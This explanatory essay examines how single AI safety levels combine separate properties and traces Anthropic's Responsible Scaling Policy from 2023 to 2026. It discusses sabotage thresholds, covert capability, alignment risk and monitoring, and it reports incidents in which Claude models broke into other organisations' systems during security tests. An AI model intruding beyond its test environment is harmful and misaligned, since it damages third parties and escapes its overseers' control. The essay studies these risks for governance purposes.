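# Single safety levels and the separate properties of AI systems they combine

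## How one level can stand for several properties

A safety level is a position on an ordered scale that someone assigns to a system, a product or an organisation, usually to determine which precautions apply. Standards bodies and governments have graded computer security, industrial control systems and driving automation this way, and AI developers now do something similar with their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, compares several developers' safety frameworks and finds that they cover similar risks with different tiers. One framework has three tiers for misuse, the highest of which rules out deployment. Another has levels numbered up to 4, at which the developer applies its maximum safety and security measures. A *level scheme* is an arrangement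 that places every item on one such scale.

A single level often covers more than one property. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) points out, for example, that the triggers for Anthropic's third level included "low-level autonomous capabilities". How much a model does on its own is a separate property from how much it knows.

Suppose AI system A is better at science and programming than system B, but runs on a closed network without tools, and staff read each output before anyone acts on it. System B does worse on every technical test, but it has the passwords to a company's servers, it can send email and spend money, and nobody looks at its logs until something breaks. Someone who worries about thieves copying the model will probably give A the higher level, while someone who worries about what the system might do next week will give it to B.

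*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, would describe the pair with separate variables for capability, autonomy, external access, persistence and strategic competence. It adds a variable for the weakness of safeguards because the others describe only what a system could do or has permission to do, and containment or monitoring may stop a dangerous activity from succeeding. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) combines such properties into a tier. It grades autonomy from 0, for a system that only responds to direct prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create sub-agents or modify its own deployment. A grade of 3 or 4 pushes a system toward Tier 3 even when its capability alone would put it in Tier 2. Under that rule, B could end up in the same tier as A or a higher one.

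### Ordinal scales, profiles and dominance

The standard account of what a rank can and cannot express comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. His *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) distinguishes four kinds of scale. A nominal scale only labels things, like the numbers on football shirts. An ordinal scale ranks them, like the hardness scale for minerals. An interval scale has equal units but an arbitrary zero, like degrees Celsius. A ratio scale has equal units and a true zero, like length.

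Stevens distinguished types of scale by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they carry. An ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the order, so levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 could just as well be numbered 1, 2, 10 and 50. The same item remains the median after such a change, but the mean may fall at a different place in the order. Stevens warned that means of ranks are wrong to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal, but he did not want to ban them, since they often led to useful results in practice. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected to the whole typology, and in particular to software that used it to guide data analysis. Their objection is a reason to accept averaging when it works, but it does not give safety levels a unit, because the definition of an ordinal scale does not require the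 step from level 1 to level 2 to equal the step from level 2 to level 3.

A *dimension* is a property that an assessor can grade separately, and a *profile* is a system's list of grades, one for each dimension. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) profiled four systems, including Waymo's driverless car and AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. They graded each system's autonomy, efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings, and how consequential those surroundings are), the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and generality. In the last three columns below, simple rules turn each profile into one number.

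| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Highest grade | Lowest grade | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 14 |

One profile *dominates* another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dominates both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and the Waymo car dominates AlphaGo. Two profiles are *incomparable* if each is higher than the other on at least one dimension, as in the other three of the six pairs. For example, the car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but less generality. The car ranks above Claude by the sum of the grades, below it by the lowest grade, and equal to it by the highest grade. The grades alone give no reason to prefer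 any of these rankings.

### Three meanings of "independent"

People who object to single levels often say that the underlying properties are independent, or orthogonal. They may mean only that the properties can vary separately, which is the sense that matters for level schemes. For example, a person can be tall and light. Similarly, a developer can give the same model tools in one product and none in another, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the same model's profile may vary hugely with its environment and tools.

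The claim that the properties are uncorrelated is much stronger than the claim that they are separable. It means that, among existing systems, a high grade on one property does not make a high or low grade on another more likely. Height and weight are separable but correlated. Capability and autonomy may well be correlated too, if developers hand more work to the models that do it better.

Properties can also interact in producing risk, so that the risk added by a step up on one depends on the grades of the others. Suppose people make 100 attempts to misuse a model, and a gain in capability raises the share of attempts that would succeed without safeguards from 10% to 20%. The gain adds ten successes if there are no safeguards, but an average of only 0.1 if safeguards stop 99 attempts in 100. Capability and safeguards are separable in this example and might be uncorrelated across many models,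 but the effect of one depends almost entirely on the other. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* relies on such an interaction when it justifies its treatment of autonomy on the grounds that autonomy multiplies the consequences of a misuse or malfunction.

If the properties can vary separately, two systems can be incomparable, with each better than the other on a different property. Correlation between the properties affects how common such pairs are, and interaction between them affects which rule for combining the grades makes sense.

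### Rules for turning a profile into a level

An *aggregation rule* turns a profile into one level. Under a cumulative checklist, an item reaches a level when it meets every requirement of that level and all lower levels. If each level requires a minimum grade on every dimension, the checklist gives the same result as taking the lowest grade. This suits properties where one weak part can compromise the whole, as in a security system. Taking the highest grade suits dangers, any one of which would justify precautions.

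In a sum, by contrast, a surplus on one dimension makes up for a deficit on another. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide from the OECD and the European Commission's research centre to building single scores for comparing countries, calls this compensability and advises against sums where the compensation would be unacceptable. For example, an analyst who thinks that economic growth cannot make up for environmental damage should not add the two. The handbook also describes weights as value judgements, so choosing equal weights is a value judgement too.

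A lookup table assigns a level to each combination of grades. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use one to grade efficacy. Its rows show how much power the agent has to change its environment, and its columns show whether that environment is simulated, reached through human intermediaries, or physical. An agent with narrow powers in the physical world gets a 3, and so does an agent with comprehensive control of a simulation. Efficacy is therefore a level that combines two properties, although it appears as a single dimension in their profiles.

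Mathematicians have worked out which rules for combining ordinal grades depend only on the order of the grades. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, use a short example to show that averaging does not. One item has grades 3 and 5, and another has grades 1 and 8. Their means are 4 and 4.5, so the second item ranks higher. If the scale is relabelled so that 3 becomes 4 and 5 becomes 7, while 1 and 8 stay the same, the grades keep their order but the means become 5.5 and 4.5. The first item now ranks higher, and the same reversal happens if the grades are summed.

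The highest-grade and lowest-grade rules still give consistent comparisons after relabelling only if all the dimensions share a scale, so that a 3 for autonomy means the same as a 3 for security. Marichal and Mesiar show that if the scales are unrelated and an assessor may relabel each one separately, the only continuous rules that still give consistent comparisons either follow one dimension and ignore the rest or give everything the same value. A lookup table avoids this limit only because its maker has compared the grades cell by cell, adding a judgement about their relative weight that the grades do not contain.

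### What the highest grade leaves out

Counting the profiles at each level gives an idea of how much a rule discards. Four dimensions with four grades each allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 profiles. Under the highest-grade rule, only the profile with all four grades equal to 1 is at level 1. There are 2⁴ = 16 profiles with no grade above 2, including that one, so 15 are at level 2. Similarly, 3⁴ = 81 profiles have no grade above 3, so 81 − 16 = 65 are at level 3. The remaining 175 are at level 4.

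More than two thirds of the possible profiles thus share the top level. These 175 profiles range from 4, 1, 1, 1 to 4, 4, 4, 4, and 108 of them have the top grade in just one dimension. The lowest-grade rule reverses the distribution, with 175 profiles on level 1 and only one on level 4. A sum spreads the profiles over 13 totals, but 44 of them still add up to 10, including 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 4, 4.

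These are counts of possible profiles, and real systems are not spread evenly across them. If nearly all real systems were graded 1, 1, 1, 1 or 4, 4, 4, 4, the highest-grade rule would lose almost no information. So it matters how often, in a pair of real systems, one is graded at least as high as the other on every dimension.

### How often two systems have a common order

The least favourable simple case compares two randomly chosen systems whose grades on different dimensions are independent and fine enough that ties never happen. The first system has a 1/2 chance of being higher on any given dimension and a (1/2)ⁿ chance of being higher on all *n* dimensions. The second system has the same chance of being higher on all of them, so one of the two dominates with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, or 2¹⁻ⁿ. That is 1/2 for two dimensions, 1/4 for three and 1/8 for four.

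*Linear Extensions and Comparable Pairs in Partial Orders* (2016) describes the same construction in another form, in which one makes several random rankings of the same items and keeps only the order on which they all agree. Little of that order is left in a large group. According to *On increasing sequences formed by points from a random finite subset* (2025), the longest list that can be fully ranked among *N* random points in *t* dimensions grows no faster than *N* to the power 1/*t*. With four dimensions, having sixteen times as many systems would only about double the length of the longest list that anyone could rank without an aggregation rule.

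Real grades are coarse, so profiles often tie on a dimension, and ties make more pairs comparable. With four equally likely grades, one profile is at least as high as another on a given dimension with probability 10/16. Across four dimensions, about 30% of random pairs have a common order, counting identical profiles as comparable, up from 12.5% without ties. Only part of that agreement is real, because the grades are too coarse to register some differences.

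Correlation helps a good deal more. Suppose that two properties follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve, extended to two variables) with correlation *r*. The differences between two random systems on the two properties then also have correlation *r*, and a result known as Sheppard's theorem, which Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, set out along with its extensions to three and four variables, gives the chance that both differences are positive as 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/2π. Both are negative equally often. Doubling the expression gives the chance that one system dominates:

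1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

The table shows the result for two dimensions and the matching values for three and four, where every pair of dimensions has the same correlation.

| Correlation | Two dimensions | Three dimensions | Four dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

At a correlation of 0.8, which most researchers would call strong, a fifth of pairs still rank differently on two dimensions, and more than a third do not rank the same way on all of four dimensions. For two dimensions, an evaluator can use Kendall's tau to calculate the share of pairs ordered alike without assuming a normal distribution. Tau measures how far two rankings agree and equals the share of pairs they order alike minus the share they order oppositely, so without ties the share ordered alike is (1 + tau)/2. *Kendall Correlation Coefficient for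 non-Identically Distributed Variables* (2026) restates that tau equals (2/π) arcsin(*r*) for normal variables, in which case the two methods give the same answer.

How often one item dominates another varies widely across real datasets. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, counted dominance in 51 datasets from fields including medicine and sports, with between 3 and 21 attributes each. On average, one item dominated or equalled the other in 25% of pairs. The median was 16%, and individual datasets ranged from 0 to 91%. When Şimşek reduced each numeric attribute to two values, high and low, the average rose to 51%, again because of ties.

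*DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for testing the safety of language models, produced a comparable but narrower finding for AI. It scored 14 models on nine kinds of severe risk. No model came first on more than two of the nine, and eight different models came first on at least one, so no model dominated all the others. Many pairs of models might still have ranked in the same order on all nine risks, and the average scores fell into fairly clear tiers, with about 13 percentage points between the highest and the lowest.

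### When one scale is enough

A single scale is well justified if one property matters so much that the others can hardly change the verdict. Şimşek's exact condition for this, when attributes are either present or absent, is that each weight exceeds the sum of all the weights after it, as in 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125. The first attribute on which two items differ then settles the comparison, because the later attributes together carry too little weight to reverse it. Few of the 51 datasets reliably had such weights. Even so, in the median numeric dataset, a rule that used only the first attribute to differ was 96% as accurate as a formula that used every attribute. In a safety scheme, one ability, such as helping to make a pathogen, might outweigh everything else about a model.

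A single scale also works well when the properties are strongly correlated. The pairs of systems that remain incomparable then tend to be close to each other, so ranking them in the wrong order does little harm. Whether AI abilities are correlated strongly enough for this has to be measured. Correlations among abilities would not settle the case of systems A and B, because a developer can change access and monitoring in an afternoon. A correlation across last year's products is weak evidence about a product that someone has deliberately set up differently.

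The remaining way to justify a single level is to measure the properties in a common unit. Şimşek compares two piles of American coins. One has six one-dollar coins, four fifty-cent coins and two ten-cent coins, and the other has three, five and one of each. Neither pile dominates, because the second has more fifty-cent coins, but the first is clearly worth more, at $8.20 against $5.60. For AI systems, the common unit could be expected harm. An assessor would multiply the probability of each bad outcome by its severity and add up the products. This calculation needs actual quantities, though, and grades can't replace them. Risk matrices, the charts that combine a grade for likelihood with a grade for severity, have the same problem. For rare or unprecedented kinds of harm, the quantities are mostly guesses.

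### What would count as a profile doing better

Summaries are meant to discard information, so the fact that a level does so is not an argument against it. The OECD handbook lists several advantages of single scores. They are easier for the public to interpret than many separate indicators, they support decisions, and they attract attention. The handbook also warns that they can hide serious failings on some dimensions and make it harder to find the right remedy. Whether a profile, which reports each property separately, is worth providing depends on what people do with it.

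The most direct test of a profile is whether it leads to better decisions than a single level. If every profile on a level leads to the same action, the level is enough to choose that action. A profile becomes useful when two systems on the same level need different treatment. System A above mainly needs protection against theft, while system B needs narrower permissions and someone to read its logs. Giving both "level 3" and the same standard package of safeguards would waste money on the wrong safeguards for at least one of them.

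Readers also have to understand a profile of separate grades. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) examined whether people choose a dominant option at least as consistently as they choose any option that involves a trade-off. No problem showed a significant failure in choices between goods with several attributes or between payments at different dates, but 10% of the problems did in choices between lotteries. People seem to handle several grades well enough when one option is at least as good on all of them. But a single level would also work in those cases. A profile's advantage over a level has to come from pairs in which each system is better on some property, and these are the hardest pairs for readers to compare.

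Each rule can also be gamed in a different way, with effort that improves the grade without reducing the underlying risk. Under a sum, a company can earn the easiest points and leave its worst weakness alone. Under the highest-grade rule, a system already at the top level can get worse on every other dimension without its level changing. The lowest-grade rule at least directs effort to the weakest point, though it doesn't reward improvements anywhere else. Profiles can be gamed too, because a seller can advertise the flattering grade and omit the others.

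Finally, the gains from separate grades have to justify the extra work. Most of that work falls on whoever must act on the grades, since a properly assigned single level requires the same four assessments. A scheme with four levels needs four sets of precautions, while a regulator who receives four grades, each on a four-point scale, needs an answer for each of 256 combinations or a rule that groups them, which is again an aggregation rule. One solution is to attach separate precautions to separate dimensions, so that security measures depend on one grade and limits on access depend on another. This works as long as the dimensions do not interact much.

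## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic moved from a single numbered scale to something close to a system of separate thresholds, each with its own precautions. The change took nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons for most of the revisions. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

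### One number for a model and its safeguards

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) began in September 2023 as a list of if-then commitments. If a model turned out to have a certain dangerous ability, Anthropic would put certain safeguards in place. A single number, the AI Safety Level (ASL), described both the abilities and the safeguards, so an ASL-3 model was one whose abilities called for ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above mostly undefined, but it promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

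Anthropic modelled its levels loosely on biosafety levels, the four grades of containment for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Staff work on an open bench at level 1, while at level 4 they wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle everything inside closed cabinets. Biologists grade the microbes themselves on a different scale of four risk groups, based on how serious a disease the microbe causes, how easily it spreads, and whether a treatment or vaccine exists.

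A microbe's risk group and the biosafety level used to contain it often match, but they can differ because the right containment also depends on what people are doing with the microbe. American guidelines put HIV in risk group 3, yet hospital laboratories test patients' blood for it at biosafety level 2. A plant that grows the virus in large, concentrated volumes needs level 3. In 2020 the World Health Organization loosened the link further by advising laboratories to base precautions on an assessment of the particular work.

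Anthropic's 2023 scheme had no separate equivalent of the risk group. Calling a model "ASL-3" could mean that it was dangerous, that it was well guarded, or both. The ambiguity did little harm as long as Anthropic matched the safeguards to the model, but it left no simple way to describe a mismatch, which is what a safety policy most needs to identify.

The scheme also combined two kinds of danger. As under the highest-grade rule, a model could reach level 3 either because it would help people cause a catastrophe or because it had a modest ability to copy itself, adapt and keep running without human help.

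### How the thresholds separated from the levels

In October 2024, version 2.0 limited the term "ASL" to groups of safeguards. It introduced "Capability Threshold" for the abilities that require stronger safeguards, so the policy now had counterparts to both the risk group and the containment level. The ASL-3 safeguards were also split into two standards, and reaching a threshold could require either one. The Deployment Standard covered misuse by the model's users, and the Security Standard covered theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

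In the same revision, Anthropic reduced the autonomy trigger to a "checkpoint" that would prompt further testing. It had come to believe that the modest autonomy described in 2023 did not need ASL-3 safeguards, and said it had chosen the trigger partly to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. For a year, the scheme had put a modestly autonomous model on the same level as one that could help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic could correct this without changing how it treated biology only because it had separated the two triggers.

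In March 2025, version 2.1 split the threshold for automated AI research into one for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and another for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It dropped its promise to define each next level in advance, saying that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it would review the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

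The old promise made sense only if dangerous abilities arrived together. If models pass a biology threshold long before they pass one for automated research, no single generation of models corresponds to "the next level". The numbers of the standards and thresholds already no longer always matched, since the ASL-3 Security Standard applied to both a weapons threshold called CBRN-3 and a research threshold called AI R&D-4.

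Version 2.2 followed in May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. It no longer required the Security Standard to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Previously the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under the control of a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft. It argued that the research threat came mainly from an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

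That argument is reasonable, but a single level cannot reflect it because it depends on matching each safeguard to a particular threat. Anthropic kept the name "ASL-3" even though the standard now required less protection against insiders than it had in April, so anyone who knew only that Anthropic had activated ASL-3 would not have known about the change.

### The table in version 3

Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in February 2026. Version 3 has a table of four thresholds, and for each of them it separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A condensed form, as of version 3.4, looks like this:

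| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model can replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |
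| AI systems in high-stakes settings could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage | Regular reports on capabilities, propensities, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not do so |
| AI automates or dramatically accelerates research in key fields | Security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments and outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves |

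The levels now have a smaller role, which Anthropic explains in Appendix B of the policy. It still uses "ASL" to refer to the safeguards it maintains for existing models, such as "ASL-3 protections". For future abilities, it found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid", and now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about the risk and which attackers the argument has to cover.

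The rows of this table combine separate properties. The sabotage threshold, for example, combines how much people rely on a system, what it has access to, how well it pursues goals on its own, and how well it can deceive. A company could cross it without training a new model, by giving an existing one more access. Grouping these properties is sensible because they interact. A deceptive model with no access, for instance, can do little. But a "yes" in this row does not show which of the four properties has changed.

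Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for automated research, which currently applies only to AI research. The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches twice its normal rate and automation is plausibly one of the reasons. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow by a factor of 3 in a normal year, their combined growth is a factor of 9. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a factor of 81 (9 × 9). Anthropic revised the wording in version 3.1 to rule out reading this as a doubling of researchers' productivity, which would be a different and probably easier achievement.

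Anthropic revised the threshold again in version 3.4. The threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. The same model could therefore meet the threshold or fall short of it, depending on how quickly Anthropic's supply of computing power was growing. The threshold thus partly measures the company and its circumstances.

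### The profile of a 2026 model

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long account of tests and risks, with each major model. The cards now report a separate judgement on each risk. CB-1 is the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 is the threshold for help with novel ones. The entries below come from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. They also come from two commentaries on the November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

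| Models | Chemical and biological weapons | Automated AI research | Alignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | CB-1 but not CB-2 | Low risk; acceleration in line with current trends | Low |
| Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Treated as CB-1 but not CB-2 | At or slightly above Mythos 5.1; far from replacing researchers | Low |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Not CB-2 | Threshold not met, with some uncertainty | Low |

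For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic relied on a comparison with Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. In the *System Card* (2026), it judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, and it found no new concerning alignment properties. This resembles an argument from dominance, in which the verdict on an old model also covers a new one that is no more dangerous in any respect. The argument is weakened by comparing overall capability, because a model can be no more capable overall and still be better at one dangerous task.

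Even a separate judgement such as "not CB-2" can rest on mixed evidence. Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards, quotes results from an exercise in which teams of experts worked on difficult biology problems with Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in the 16 hours available without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how novel its ideas were. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear how high a score would have changed its judgement.

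Mowshowitz disagreed with the judgement on automated research. A few days before the release, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In a separate evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results can be verified, but thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the filing is compatible with the card, because the card is about only one model.

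It does mean that the question "has Anthropic crossed the threshold for automated research?" had two answers in the same week. The difference matters because the policy imposes some duties only for "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross this threshold. For example, if a risk report covers such a model and its public version omits important information, Anthropic must have outsiders review the full report.

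### Fable and Mythos

Fable and Mythos show most clearly that a single level cannot describe both a model and its safeguards, because they are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and run infrastructure. Fable 5 passed queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set these safeguards cautiously, so they sometimes caught harmless requests, but on average they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the safeguards in some areas.

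The arrangement has continued. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone, while organisations with a legitimate need can apply to use Mythos.

Under the 2023 meaning of a level, both products would have the same level as models but different levels as sets of safeguards. The 2024 meaning removes this contradiction, but it does not show which product carries more risk. Mythos has weaker safeguards, but Fable has far more users, most of them unvetted, so their profiles are incomparable. To rank them, Anthropic would have to estimate how often unvetted users get past Fable's safeguards and how often an approved organisation misuses Mythos or loses control of its account.

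Cybersecurity accounts for much of the difference between the two products, but the policy's table doesn't give it its own row. Anthropic reports its cyber evaluations in a separate part of the system card. A profile can omit an important property, as a level can, but the omission is easier to notice when the other properties are named.

### How a better-aligned model can be riskier

Alignment risk is the risk that a model causes harm by pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic judged the model to be the best-aligned it had produced, but also judged its alignment risk to be higher than that of previous models, though still very low.

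Both judgements can be true, because the risk depends on at least three factors: how often a model has enough access to do serious harm, how often it tries, and how often it succeeds. Better alignment reduces only how often it tries. The following invented numbers show how the factors combine.

| | Older model | Newer model | Newer model with more access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with enough access to do serious harm | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
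| Harmful attempts per task | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Expected attempts | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Expected successes | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The newer model is one-fifth as likely to attempt harm, but ten times more likely to succeed when it does, so the risk doubles. If people trust it more and give it three times as many sensitive tasks, the risk is six times that of the older model. Restricting it to 2,500 such tasks would reduce the expected number of successes to 0.05, half the older model's figure. An assessor who ranked the models by alignment alone would put them in the wrong order in the second and third columns. The example assumes that every success does equal harm, although a more capable model could probably do more damage each time.

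Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four real cases involving the same factors, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were capable enough to do this, and they were running without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, as is normal in such tests. The testers had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Without that error, the same abilities and behaviour would have harmed nobody.

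These incidents also affected the grade. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behave in cybersecurity evaluations. The grade therefore depends on how certain Anthropic is about its models as well as on how they behave. A higher risk grade for a new model might mean that the model is worse or that Anthropic has become less certain about all its models.

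Smaller changes may not affect the grade. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The grade alone would not have shown that increase. Similar grades are also easy to confuse. In June, Anthropic corrected the summary of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the summary gave the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed assessment gave it as "very low".

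### What "low" rested on

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* divides its argument about alignment risk into separate claims. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. It also argues that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, but unknown to Anthropic, is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, the report considers safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. These claims differ in strength, and the final grade combines them in one word.

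Three METR researchers examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

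The review was fairly brief, and METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. If anything, Anthropic's power to block the criticisms makes them more credible, since it had little reason to let through any that it could easily show to be wrong.

METR and Anthropic thus gave the same grade for different reasons. If good alignment keeps the risk low, a more capable model trained in the same way may also be safe, but if limited capability keeps it low, every improvement in capability removes some of the protection. Anthropic accepts in its policy that the case for safety may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations" and will need other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

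By November, METR had found Mythos 5.2 substantially stronger than its predecessor on verifiable tasks, and the alignment grade was still "low". The grade may well have been right, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with it. But an argument from limited capability that worked in July gives weaker support for the same grade in November. Reporting separate judgements on covert capability, propensity and safeguards would have shown whether the support for the grade had changed.

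METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found a similar gap between a risk grade and a threshold. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These two judgments were reported separately. A single level could not have reflected both, because the threshold was a reason to raise it and the low risk was a reason to leave it unchanged.

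### Better measurement or weaker commitments

Anthropic gave several reasons for version 3, and only some concern the use of levels. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

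Replacing a level with separate thresholds does not solve this measurement problem. The biology threshold was already separate, and Anthropic still could not tell whether its models had passed it. Separate thresholds only keep uncertainty about biology from affecting judgements about everything else.

The other main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Some safeguards that higher levels might require are also beyond any one company. RAND, a research institute, describes the top level of its security scale for model weights, which should withstand the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic added that governments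 had been slow to act and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It could have defined levels 4 and 5 to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

These arguments are reasons against a company promising to meet a demanding standard on its own. They would apply equally to a policy with one level or many thresholds.

Critics of version 3 can point out that it weakens an earlier commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In version 3, Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. For models that could help develop novel weapons, it recommends that developers have security roughly in line with the second-highest level on RAND's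 scale, but Anthropic itself commits only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Some conditional commitments remain. For example, if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay published on the day of the release, predicts that the move away from "hard commitments" will upset people, but argues that the earlier commitments were never as hard as they looked. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair correction, though a company that has to revise a public promise faces criticism that it would have avoided by never making the promise.

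Anthropic separated its thresholds from its levels in October 2024 and kept its firm commitment for another sixteen months, so dropping the levels did not cause it to drop the commitment. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 show that a company can have a profile of thresholds and still promise to stop if it cannot meet them. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the 2024 and 2025 revisions, before the 2026 revision weakened the commitments.

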